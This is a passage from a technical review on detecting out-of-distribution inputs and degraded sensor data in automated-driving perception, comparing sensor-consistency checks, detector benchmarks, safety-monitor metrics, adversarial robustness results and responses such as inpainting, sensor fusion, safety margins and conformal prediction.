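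Radar research has continued in this direction. *FARE* (2025), for example, combines OOD detection with radar-based face recognition. Li and colleagues' review lists ten works for lidar and only four for radar, one of them from Kahya's group. These studies therefore give no miss rates for interference or mud on an automotive radar, or for the pedestrians that a perception network overlooks as a result. Engineers have to measure both on their own radar.

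### Matching the object lists of several sensors

A car with several sensors can also compare their outputs. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman treat such checks as a separate class of monitor, which they call inconsistency-based. The comparison needs a separate object list from each sensor. If the perception network fuses camera and lidar data early, it does not produce separate lists, so the car has to run an additional network for each sensor.

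Suppose the three sensors report the following positions, in metres ahead of the car and to its left. The last column gives the standard deviation of the errors in each direction. All numbers are illustrative.

| Sensor | Objects | Error ahead, sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Car (46.0, −3.1) | 2.5, 0.3 |
| Lidar | Pedestrian (30.2, 2.0), car (48.1, −3.0) | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Radar | R1 (30.0, 1.2), R2 (48.3, −2.1), R3 (60.0, 3.0) | 0.3, 1.0 |

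The camera is imprecise about distance and the radar about direction. The check therefore measures how far apart two positions are relative to the errors of both sensors:

d² = Δx² / (σ²ₓ,₁ + σ²ₓ,₂) + Δy² / (σ²ᵧ,₁ + σ²ᵧ,₂)

The lidar's pedestrian and R1 differ by 0.2 metres in the forward direction and 0.8 metres sideways, so d² = 0.04/0.13 + 0.64/1.04 = 0.92 and d = 0.96. If both positions belong to the same object, d is below 2.45 in 95% of cases, so the check accepts the match. The lidar's car matches R2 (d = 1.04) and the camera's car (d = 0.88), although the camera's position for it is two metres closer. The camera's car does not match the pedestrian (d = 15.5), and R3 matches nothing. When many objects are close together, an assignment algorithm chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

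All three sensors have found the car. The lidar and radar have found the pedestrian, but the camera has not. Before the check counts this as a miss, it has to confirm that the pedestrian was in the camera's field of view and not hidden, for example behind a parked van that only the lidar on the roof can see over. The disagreement can then be scored separately for each sensor:

- Missed objects: the camera missed one of the two objects on which the lidar and radar agree. The lidar and radar each missed none.
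- Unsupported objects: one of the radar's three objects, R3, has no match.

A single frame is weak evidence, so the check adds up these counts over time. If a clean camera misses one object in ten, it has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of missing six or more out of ten. This calculation assumes the misses are independent, so it needs ten different objects rather than ten frames of the same pedestrian.

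Timing errors can cause false disagreements between sensors. A 50-millisecond delay can produce an offset of one metre, which is 2.8 times the combined error of lidar and radar in the direction of travel. The check would then reject a correct match, so it first has to adjust all positions to the same moment.

By contrast, misalignment can go unnoticed because the offset it causes can stay within the matching tolerance. Turning a camera by one degree shifts an object at thirty metres by about 0.5 metres. The combined sideways error of camera and lidar is 0.36 metres, so a shift of this size still leaves most pairs matched. Averaging over 100 different objects reduces the random error to about 0.04 metres, which makes a constant offset of 0.5 metres obvious. A consistency check should therefore record the average offset as well as missing matches.

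### Why agreement proves little in fog

Comparing sensors works only if they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 70% in dense fog, and that their misses are independent within each condition. For every 100 pedestrians, the result is:

| | Clear air | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors find the pedestrian | 96 | 9 |
| Only one does, so the lists disagree | 4 | 42 |
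| Neither does, so both lists are empty | 0.04 | 49 |

The lidar detects 98% of the pedestrians that the camera misses in clear air, but only 30% in fog. The true figure in fog is probably lower, because distant pedestrians are harder for both sensors to detect. In the worst case, both sensors miss the same 70 people, and comparing their outputs reveals none of these misses.

An empty list is therefore weaker evidence of a clear road in fog than in clear air. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a pedestrian is ahead before both sensors report an empty road. Their reports lower that chance to about 1 in 250,000 in clear air, but only to about 1 in 200 in fog.

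Testers can overlook this if they use average miss rates. If 1% of driving takes place in dense fog, each sensor misses 2.7% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 7 pedestrians in 10,000 are missed by both sensors. The actual figure is 53 in 10,000, more than seven times as many, and nearly all of these misses occur in fog.

The check between sensors still helps to recognise fog on a busy road, because the sensors' detections conflict for many objects. The dangerous case is a quiet road with a single pedestrian, where there may be no conflicting detections.

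Like fog, a fault in a shared clock or power supply can disturb several sensors at once. Shared training data can also make them fail together. If the camera and lidar networks were both trained on a dataset without overturned trucks, both may miss one on the road, even in perfect visibility. A consistency check therefore gives little protection against semantic shift unless one of the sensors detects objects by a different principle, such as grouping lidar points by geometry without assigning a class.

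Radar can help in fog because fog hardly affects it. If it misses 40% of pedestrians in any weather, the share that all three sensors miss in dense fog falls from 49% to about 20%. But in another 29% of cases, only the radar reports the pedestrian, and its detection list looks just like the one with R3 in the example. In clear air, the system might reasonably dismiss R3 as a ghost because two other sensors contradict it, but in fog the same majority vote would remove the only evidence of a pedestrian.

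The vote must therefore account for each sensor's condition. Image contrast, lidar backscatter or a visibility meter can indicate fog even when all object lists are empty. When they do, the system should stop treating an empty camera or lidar list as evidence that the road is clear.

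## How detectors compare on perturbed sensor data

An engineer choosing between detectors needs results for several of them on the same perturbed data. Such comparisons are rare for vehicles, and the three most relevant cover only cameras.

A benchmark presented at the AST software-testing conference in April 2026 compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. One family scores an image by its reconstruction error, another by the density of the training data around it, and a third by its distance from the training data. The fourth uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The test software generated the OOD inputs with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to mislead a network.

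Distance-based detectors did best overall and were the most consistent across datasets and perturbations, with density-based ones close behind. The other two families fluctuated more and were less reliable under attacks and complex perturbations. The benchmark also measured the time per image and the F1 score at five thresholds. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of OOD inputs caught. These measures are closer to practice than the AUROC alone. But the ranking reflects how well each family recognises artificial changes, not real fog or perception errors.

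### Pretrained vision models in different conditions

Keser and colleagues tested detectors built on large pretrained vision models on individual conditions. Their normal images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They added simulated fog, lens flare and raindrops to similar images, and took real fog, night, rain and snow from another dataset, ACDC. The table shows FPR95, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. It covers one version of each of three pretrained models, combined with a Gaussian mixture or a normalizing flow.

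| Condition | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, flow | DINOv2, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated light fog | 79% | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated dense fog | 17% | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Simulated lens flare | 26% | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Simulated drops on the lens | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 16% | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 10% | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 60% | 35% | 22% | 58% |
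| Real snow | 24% | 4% | 3% | 28% |

Grounding DINO with a flow is the best of these combinations in simulated conditions and at night, while CLIP is better in real rain and slightly better in real fog and snow. An engineer who tested only on simulated weather would have rejected CLIP. DINOv2 does worst of the three models with a flow in every condition, even though this version describes each image with 1,536 numbers, more than either of the others. Its features may be less sensitive to image quality, which would help it recognise objects but not fog.

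A detector that recognises raindrops on the lens may still miss rain in the scene. The simulated rain puts drops on the lens, and Grounding DINO with a flow recognised practically all of those images as out-of-distribution. The ACDC images show rain only in the scene, and the same detector accepted 35% of them as in-distribution.

The results for real weather may also be somewhat too good. For these tests, Keser and colleagues added clear-weather ACDC images to the Cityscapes images in both the training data and the normal test set. All the bad-weather images come from ACDC, so if a detector rated ACDC scenes as slightly more unusual than Cityscapes scenes, part of its score would reflect the difference between the datasets rather than the weather.

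They also compared their detectors with seven scores computed from a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The table shows the AUROC for four of those scores and three flow-based detectors. The real obstacles are small objects on the road, and a generative model painted the artificial ones into the image.

| Detector | Dense fog | Drops on the lens | Real obstacles | Artificial objects |
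|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score (GradNorm) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the predictions | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Energy score | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, flow | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, flow | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Grounding DINO, flow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

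The energy score and the nearest-neighbour distance are close to chance in fog. *Position*, a 2025 paper, argues that using a classifier's features or uncertainty to detect OOD inputs is wrong in principle. A network that has learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture contains features that distinguish the two animals. The gradient score, which measures how strongly the output depends on the network's weights, shows that a task network can still contain good evidence of fog. But it was worse than chance at detecting the artificial objects, so it is not a general OOD detector.

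The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but were trained differently. The version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognised fog and lens drops better, while the CLIP version was better with unknown objects. If the operational design domain excludes unknown objects, as it might on a closed track, an ordinary pretrained network like the ImageNet version could be enough.

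These scores measure how well a detector recognises a condition, not whether the perception network can cope with it. Keser and colleagues tested the link between the two by filtering Indian street scenes, and the table gives the results for all three of their segmentation networks. The score in the table is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
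|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks improve at each step, so familiarity gives some indication of errors. But discarding three quarters of the images gains only four to six points. At the usual 95% threshold, the same detector would accept almost none of the Indian scenes, including those where segmentation works nearly as well as it ever does on Indian scenes.

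### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues evaluated monitors by their effect on errors, using a small network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They compared three monitors: one for the operational design domain (ODD), which checks the aircraft's position and attitude, their limits on image statistics, and the box abstraction on the network's activations. If f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ the correct output, and m(xᵢ) = 1 means that the monitor rejects the image, then

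safety gain = (1/n) · Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1]

residual hazard = (1/n) · Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0]

availability cost = (1/n) · Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's error rate, and safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images rejected. An output counts as wrong if the network misses the runway, detects one that does not exist, or draws a box whose overlap with the true box is less than 70% of the total area the two boxes cover.

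The table shows the results for the 2,212 unperturbed test images. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accept.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
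| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and image statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image statistics and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors nearly halve the hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, since the combined safety gain is about three quarters of the sum of the individual gains. But the last column suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the network less often. The three monitors reject 41% of all images, and rejecting the same share at random would have achieved a safety gain of 0.082. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass.

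Only the boxes make a clear difference to the error rate on accepted inputs, which Cheng and colleagues want to limit. Adding image statistics to the other two monitors slightly raises that rate. The ODD monitor has to reject landings outside the specified approach cone even when the network gets them right. Part of the availability lost to this monitor therefore comes from the specification rather than from a fault in the monitor.

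The three metrics come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, who defined them more generally. If R(x) is a score for how safely events unfold after the system receives input x, and p(x) is how often that input occurs, then

safety gain = ∫ p(x) · (R with monitor − R without monitor) dx

In the general form, a monitor can have a negative safety gain, for example if its false alarms make a car brake on a motorway. This form can also weight errors differently, since missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one on the road. The simplified version treats a slightly misplaced runway box the same as a missed runway and assumes that rejecting an image is harmless.

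The second assumption can decide which monitor is best. Suppose every rejection makes the aircraft abandon its approach, and doing so carries a fraction w of the hazard of an undetected error. The net safety gain is then 0.097 − 0.408w for all three monitors together and 0.040 − 0.106w for the boxes alone. The combination is safer than the boxes alone only if w is below about 0.19. In good weather, w is probably well below this limit, but it might not be when the aircraft has little fuel left.

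### The same monitors on perturbed images

Dario and colleagues then applied five perturbations at three levels to the same images. The ODD monitor could not react to them because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The next table shows some of the results for the image statistics. Its last column gives the safety gain of a monitor that rejects the same number of images at random.

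| Perturbation and level | Network wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.228 |
| Defocus blur, small | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.084 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 0.421 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.075 |
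| Frosted-glass blur, large | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 0.292 |
| Fog, small | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.097 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 0.205 |

At medium defocus blur, the monitor's safety gain and availability cost add up to 1 (0.421 + 0.579), which means it rejected every image. This left no residual hazard, but the system had stopped working. An engineer who read only the residual hazard would conclude that it was operating safely.

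Medium frosted-glass blur barely changes the image statistics but damages the network almost as much as defocus blur does, and the monitor catches only 0.060 and misses 0.327. Testing only one kind of blur would therefore be misleading about how the monitor handles blur in general. The share of rejected images also jumps from 34% to 100% between small and medium defocus blur. If the network becomes unreliable somewhere between these levels, the test cannot show whether the monitor starts rejecting images at the right point.

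In nearly every row, the safety gain is about the same as for random rejection or slightly lower, as it was on the unperturbed images. Image statistics therefore help only if the perturbation makes errors much more common. The network is wrong on 42% of images with medium defocus blur, compared with 24% in light fog and 20% in clear air, so rejecting all the blurred images is easier to justify than rejecting all the foggy ones.

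The boxes do better by this comparison in fog, catching 1.5 to 1.6 times as many errors as random rejection would at all three levels. They do worse than random rejection in noise and in strong defocus blur, so an engineer cannot rely on them to compensate for the weaknesses of the image statistics. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

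### Effects of tiny changes

In 2024, researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz tested detectors for driving cameras under sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every detector. Changing a single pixel, as happens when an image sensor ages, noticeably altered detection performance. In a second study that year, they rotated, resized and compressed images, and found that detectors responded in counterintuitive ways.

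A dead pixel may change the detector's scores without affecting the perception network. Engineers usually set the threshold with images from a new camera, so if each dead pixel shifts the scores a little, the false alarm rate or the miss rate can drift over the years without any change in the software. Testers should therefore add a realistic number of dead pixels to the normal images and check whether the threshold still gives the required error rates. They should also use the vehicle's image size and compression, since a detector tuned on uncompressed images may behave differently on compressed ones.

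### Deliberate attacks

Adversarial attacks are the extreme case of small changes to an image that have large effects. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors on images altered to make a classifier fail, without targeting the detectors. The table shows the AUROC of five scores with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

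| Score | Repeated small steps | One step | Smallest possible change | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An AUROC near zero means that attacked images almost always score as more normal than untouched ones. This happens because the iterative attack makes the network very confident in a wrong class, and higher confidence makes an image look more normal under both the softmax and energy scores. An alarm based on either score would reject untouched images before attacked ones.

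The Mahalanobis distance detects the repeated attack perfectly but does no better than chance against two of the others. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and say only the two Mahalanobis methods partly succeeded. They also observe that detectors tend to do well on either attacks or natural changes, but rarely on both. These findings only partly agree with the April 2026 benchmark. Distance-based detectors performed best in both studies, but Lorenz and colleagues' results show that testing against a single attack is not enough to establish that a detector is robust.

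An attacker who knows about the detector can target it as well. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector that combines the energy score with other checks, including whether the prediction stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. In the paper's test, an attack targeted the classifier and the detector together, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. The classifier was wrong on at least 99.7% of the attacked images. At a threshold that rejects 5% of normal images, the attack evaded the detector in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the network, with only one attempt per image.

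The result is similar in simulated driving. *AD²* (2026) recorded a car's cameras in the simulator CARLA under three attacks. Images from a blurring attack were distinct from clean images, while images from the other two attacks overlapped with them. Image-quality checks may therefore detect an attack that degrades the picture, but an attacker does not need to degrade it. A safety case should not assume that any of these detectors will catch a deliberate attack.

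### Why rankings differ between studies

Distance-based detectors were the best family in the April 2026 benchmark, but the nearest-neighbour distance performed close to chance in Keser and colleagues' tests. These results are compatible because a distance depends on the features used to compute it. Keser and colleagues computed the nearest-neighbour distance on features from the segmentation network. With CLIP features, even the average similarity to the training images, one of the simplest distance-based scores, had an AUROC of 0.94 on real obstacles. The choice of features may therefore matter more than the choice of detector family.

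The features also depend on the network's training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that had the same design but different training, because this effect had received little attention. Guerin and colleagues say that a monitor's evaluation is valid only for one network in one operational design domain. If a manufacturer retrains the perception network, it has to retest any detector that reads the network's activations, even if the detector hasn't changed.

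Studies also disagree about what counts as OOD. Many tests use new classes, but a detector that detects an unknown animal may miss a dirty lens. The test data for new classes can also be wrong. *In or Out?* examined OOD test sets for networks trained on ImageNet and found that in some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from a known class. A detector that correctly accepts such an image loses points. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard collection of tests, added evaluations that consider semantic shift (new classes) and covariate shift (known classes under changed conditions) together, which raises the question of whether a foggy picture of a known object should trigger an alarm.

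The ranking of two detectors can reverse depending on whether they are scored on detecting fog or on detecting wrong outputs. In light fog, the runway network is wrong on 24.2% of images, compared with 20.2% in clear air. A monitor that rejected only the wrong outputs, and all of them, would be ideal for safety, but its AUROC as a fog detector would be only 0.52 because it would reject similar shares of foggy and clear images. A perfect fog detector would have an AUROC of 1, but it would reject every foggy image, including the 75.8% on which the network is correct.

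Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe the same effect in published methods in *ImageNet-OOD*. When the evaluation counts the network's failures and includes shifts that leave the correct label unchanged, complex detectors that led earlier rankings do about as well as the maximum softmax score, or worse. Any comparison should therefore include this simple score, because a detector that needs more computation is hard to justify if it is no better at catching the network's errors.

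Detectors also differ in how developers tune them. In the supplement to the study of 56 networks, Krumpl (2026) notes that some methods have important settings that developers tune on validation data containing OOD images. An earlier version of the paper by Keser and colleagues describes setting the alarm threshold with a few normal and OOD images, although they use only normal images to set the threshold for their FPR95 results. Tuning on such images is legitimate if the vehicle will meet the same perturbations. But if developers tune a detector on simulated fog and test it on fog from the same simulator, the result is little evidence of how it will handle a perturbation that nobody anticipated.

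One remedy is to test detectors both with and without prior access to the perturbation. *Runtime Input Monitoring of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Ballout, Berta and colleagues, 2025) compared monitors validated on noisy images with monitors exposed to noise only in the final test. For a vehicle, engineers could leave out one perturbation at a time when they tune the detector and then test on the one they left out. A large drop in performance would mean that the published figure depends on knowing the perturbation in advance.

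### The best-supported detector for each perturbation

The table combines these comparisons with the results for individual detectors. Percentages are the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. Evidence is "moderate" if at least one study used real recordings or at least two used simulated data. "Weak" means a single simulated test, conflicting results or a high miss rate, and "none" means the choice rests on reasoning about the signal. No entry meets the standard that a safety integrity level would require, so the table can only indicate which detector to test first.

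| Perturbation | Detector to test first | Main result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, camera | Density model on pretrained features | 4–8% in real fog with the better models | Moderate |
| Light fog, camera | Density model on pretrained features | 36% at best, simulated | Weak |
| Night | Density model on pretrained features | 2% at best, real | Moderate |
| Snow, camera | Density model on pretrained features | 3–4% with the better models, real | Moderate |
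| Falling rain, camera | Density model on pretrained features | 22% at best, real | Weak |
| Drops on the lens | Density model on pretrained features, or gradient score | Almost all recognised, simulated | Weak |
| Lens flare | Density model on pretrained features | 5% at best, simulated | Weak |
| Image noise | Degradation manifold | AUROC of 1.00; image statistics also reject nearly all noisy images | Moderate |
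| Strong compression | Degradation manifold | AUROC of 1.00, simulated | Weak |
| Blur | Image statistics, including edges | All medium defocus blur rejected, but only 19% of medium frosted-glass blur | Weak |
| Dead pixels, stripes | Check for fine detail early in the network | 3% on small photographs; single pixels can disturb detectors | Weak |
| Unknown obstacles, camera | Density model on pretrained features | 16% at best, real | Moderate |
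| Fog, rain or dust, lidar | Statistics of point positions and intensities | Anomalous frames identified in road recordings | Moderate |
| Lost lidar beams | Point count per beam | No comparative test | None |
| Radar interference or dirty cover | Statistics of the raw signal | No test on recorded interference or dirt | None |
| Misalignment | Average offset between sensors | No comparative test | None |
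| Deliberate attack | No suitable detector | 85–99% of attacks on the detector itself succeed | Moderate |

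## What the system does after an alarm

In the miss-rate budget for fog, a failed response to an alarm counts the same as a missed alarm, so the response needs as much testing as the detector. The possible responses differ in how much function they keep. Repairing the signal keeps the most, because the system carries on as before if the repair works. Relying on other sensors, widening safety margins and withholding doubtful predictions each give up a little more, and slowing down, handing over control or stopping gives up the most.

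### Cleaning the sensor or restoring the signal

A wiper or washer can clear mud and water from a lens, lidar window or radar cover. It costs little and restores the real signal, though the view may briefly get worse while the fluid runs off. It cannot help against fog or dead pixels, or keep up with heavy spray from a vehicle close ahead. The system should run the detector again after each wash, because an alarm that persists suggests a different cause.

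Software can correct some perturbations that leave part of the signal intact. For fog, it can solve the earlier formula for the clear-air brightness J:

J = (I − A·(1 − t)) / t

The correction requires the distance at every pixel. Dividing by t also multiplies the camera's noise by 1/t. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the noise grows by a factor of 2.5 at 30 metres and 15 at 90 metres. The correction therefore works worst for distant objects, which need it most.

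A patch of mud or paint completely hides part of the image, so the software has to fill that part in rather than correct it. Choudhry and Das (2026) tested this in *REVIVE* on 500 driving images, blocking 10% to 30% of each with artificial patterns. They compared the objects a network found in each repaired image with those it found in the original. The similarity score in the table is 1 for identical images.

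| Treatment | Similarity to the original | Original detections found again | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 59% | – |
| Median filter (removes specks) | 0.66 | 21% | 0.3 ms |
| Telea (extends the surroundings) | 0.85 | 61% | 8 ms |
| LaMa (neural network) | 0.85 | 67% | 170 ms |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 0.73 | 34% | 8,600 ms |
| Copying from an aligned clean image | 0.99 | 97% | 0.8 ms |

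The Telea method makes the images look much more like the originals, but the network finds hardly any more objects in them. One reason is that the similarity score averages over the whole image, while a distant pedestrian takes up only a few pixels. The method also has no information about what was behind the mud, so if the mud hid a pedestrian on an empty road, the most plausible filling is more road.

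An image generator can also invent objects. In the images that Stable Diffusion repaired, 603 detections matched the originals and 566 did not. Since a repaired image has no visible dirt, an OOD detector might accept it as normal. The system should therefore run the OOD detector on the raw image and keep treating the blocked area as unknown.

Copying the missing part from a clean image works almost perfectly, but only if the two images line up. The share of detections found again drops from 97% to 80% with a shift of 2 pixels, and to 60% with a shift of 20 pixels, which is about the same as with no repair. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second, the image from a camera with 32 pixels per degree shifts by 21 pixels between two frames. Mud also stays on the lens, so the last clean image soon becomes outdated. Choudhry and Das consider an overlapping camera a more realistic source for the missing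 part.

They also propose a quality gate, which rejects a repaired image if the network finds fewer of the original objects in it, or more false ones, than in the blocked image. Their full pipeline chooses between a median filter and Stable Diffusion based on the pattern of dirt. Without the gate, the pipeline lowered the share of detections found again to 30%. Adding the gate, which rejected about three quarters of the repairs, raised the share to 61%, barely more than with no repairs at all. The gate also needs the clean original image, which a car does not have, and they leave a version that works without it to future work.

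The network that outlines the blocked area may be the more useful part of the pipeline. It takes 9 milliseconds per image, and its outlines overlapped with the true ones by more than 80% for every pattern, although real mud has less regular edges. The planner can use the outline to treat that part of the view as unseen instead of empty.

### Relying more on other sensors

If a perturbation affects only one sensor, the system can give the others more weight. This suits lens dirt, glare and darkness for the camera, crosstalk for the lidar, and interference for the radar. The main drawback is that the system loses redundancy, so the next fault may leave it with no usable sensor.

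A simple system ignores a sensor as soon as its detector raises an alarm. A fusion network can instead learn to combine the sensors in a way that limits the damage. In common designs, the network merges camera and lidar features early, so a corrupted sensor can spoil the features from the intact one. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, keep them apart for longer:

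1. One shared encoder extracts features that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and size. Training pushes its camera and lidar outputs to be similar.
2. Two separate encoders extract what only one sensor can supply, such as colour from the camera.
3. Three branches, called experts, recombine these features. One relies mainly on the camera, one on the lidar, and one on both.
4. A small network, the router, looks at the features of the current frame and assigns the experts weights that add up to 1. The output is F = w₁·F₁ + w₂·F₂ + w₃·F₃.

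The first step could fail because an encoder that always outputs zeros makes the two sensors' features identical. Ding and colleagues prevent this by requiring the shared features to be good enough to detect objects on their own.

The network was trained only on clean nuScenes data and tested on simulated perturbations. The table compares its mean average precision with that of BEVFusion, which it builds on.

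| Condition | BEVFusion | Decoupled network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Heavy fog on camera and lidar | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| Heavy snow on camera and lidar | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| One of six cameras lost | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| 4 of 32 lidar beams left | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| 1 of 32 lidar beams left | 11.3 | 22.8 |
| Lidar view narrowed to 90 degrees | 16.4 | 24.6 |

In heavy fog, the loss shrinks from 9.6 points to 5.6. Ding and colleagues attribute this to fog affecting the two sensors differently, so each retains some information that the other loses. The fog was simulated, so the gain may differ on the road.

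The last two rows show the limit of this response. All six cameras still work, but the network loses about two thirds of its precision because it depends on lidar to locate objects. The system also still needs an alarm, because the network does not report when it adjusts its weights. It returns a list of objects in every condition, so the planner would get no warning that the list had become unreliable.

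### Widening safety margins

Noise, slight blur or a sparser point cloud may leave an obstacle detectable but make its estimated position less accurate. The system can then keep more distance from the obstacle. A fixed margin equal to the largest error in the test data may be too small, because the error on an OOD input can be far larger.

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, use a margin that grows with the perception network's uncertainty. They first run the network on familiar data with known answers and find the largest ratio of error to uncertainty:

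φ = max (|error| / U)

In operation, the margin for a sensor reading y is ε(y) = φ · U(y), where U(y) is the reading's uncertainty. If φ is 2 metres, a reading with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets a margin of 0.2 metres, and an unfamiliar reading with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a margin of 1 metre.

The margin then enters a control barrier function, a number h that is positive as long as the vehicle is safe. In their tests,

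h = |α| − arcsin(r/d)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, r its radius and α the angle between the vehicle's heading and the obstacle. If the obstacle has a radius of 1 metre and is 2 metres away, the vehicle has to point at least 30 degrees to one side of it. A safety filter changes the driving command u as little as possible while ensuring that

rate of change of h − ε(y) · (L₁ + L₂·‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h)

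The function κ falls to zero as h does, so h may shrink quickly while the vehicle is far from danger but must stop shrinking at the boundary. L₁ and L₂ measure how much an error in the estimated position can distort the calculation. A larger ε makes the filter intervene earlier.

Yun and Azizan simulated a small racing car with a lidar and a network trained on small round obstacles. In 1,000 runs per filter, they placed larger square, triangular and star-shaped obstacles between the car and its goal. The uncertainty estimates came from either an ensemble or SCOD, which needs only one network and measures how poorly an input fits what that network learned from its training data.

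| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Growing margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Growing margin, ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but it made the car much less useful. Its uncertainty rose so sharply on unfamiliar obstacles that the margin often left the car no way past. AUROC alone is therefore not enough to choose a detector for this response, because it measures only how the scores rank, and their size matters too.

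The absence of collisions does not prove that the margins were large enough. With SCOD, the margin covered the true distance to the obstacle in only 21% of cases. The formula assumes that the ratio of error to uncertainty is no larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which is not guaranteed. The comparison also did not include a filter with a generous fixed margin, which might have prevented the collisions too.

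In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera approached a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with a growing margin. The robot had no goal to reach, so the result doesn't show how well it could still do a task with the margin in place. In both simulations, the network always estimated the position of a single obstacle of known size. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the system has no estimated position to add a margin to.

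### Withholding a prediction

When a network finds an object but cannot classify it reliably, the system can withhold the class. Conformal prediction gives this a statistical basis by replacing the single class with a set of possible classes. It takes three steps:

1. Run the network on n labelled images that it has not seen in training, and compute the score s = −log p for each, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class.
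2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
3. For a new image, include every class for which −log p is at most q.

The set then contains the correct class with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with n = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any network, but a poor one produces large sets.

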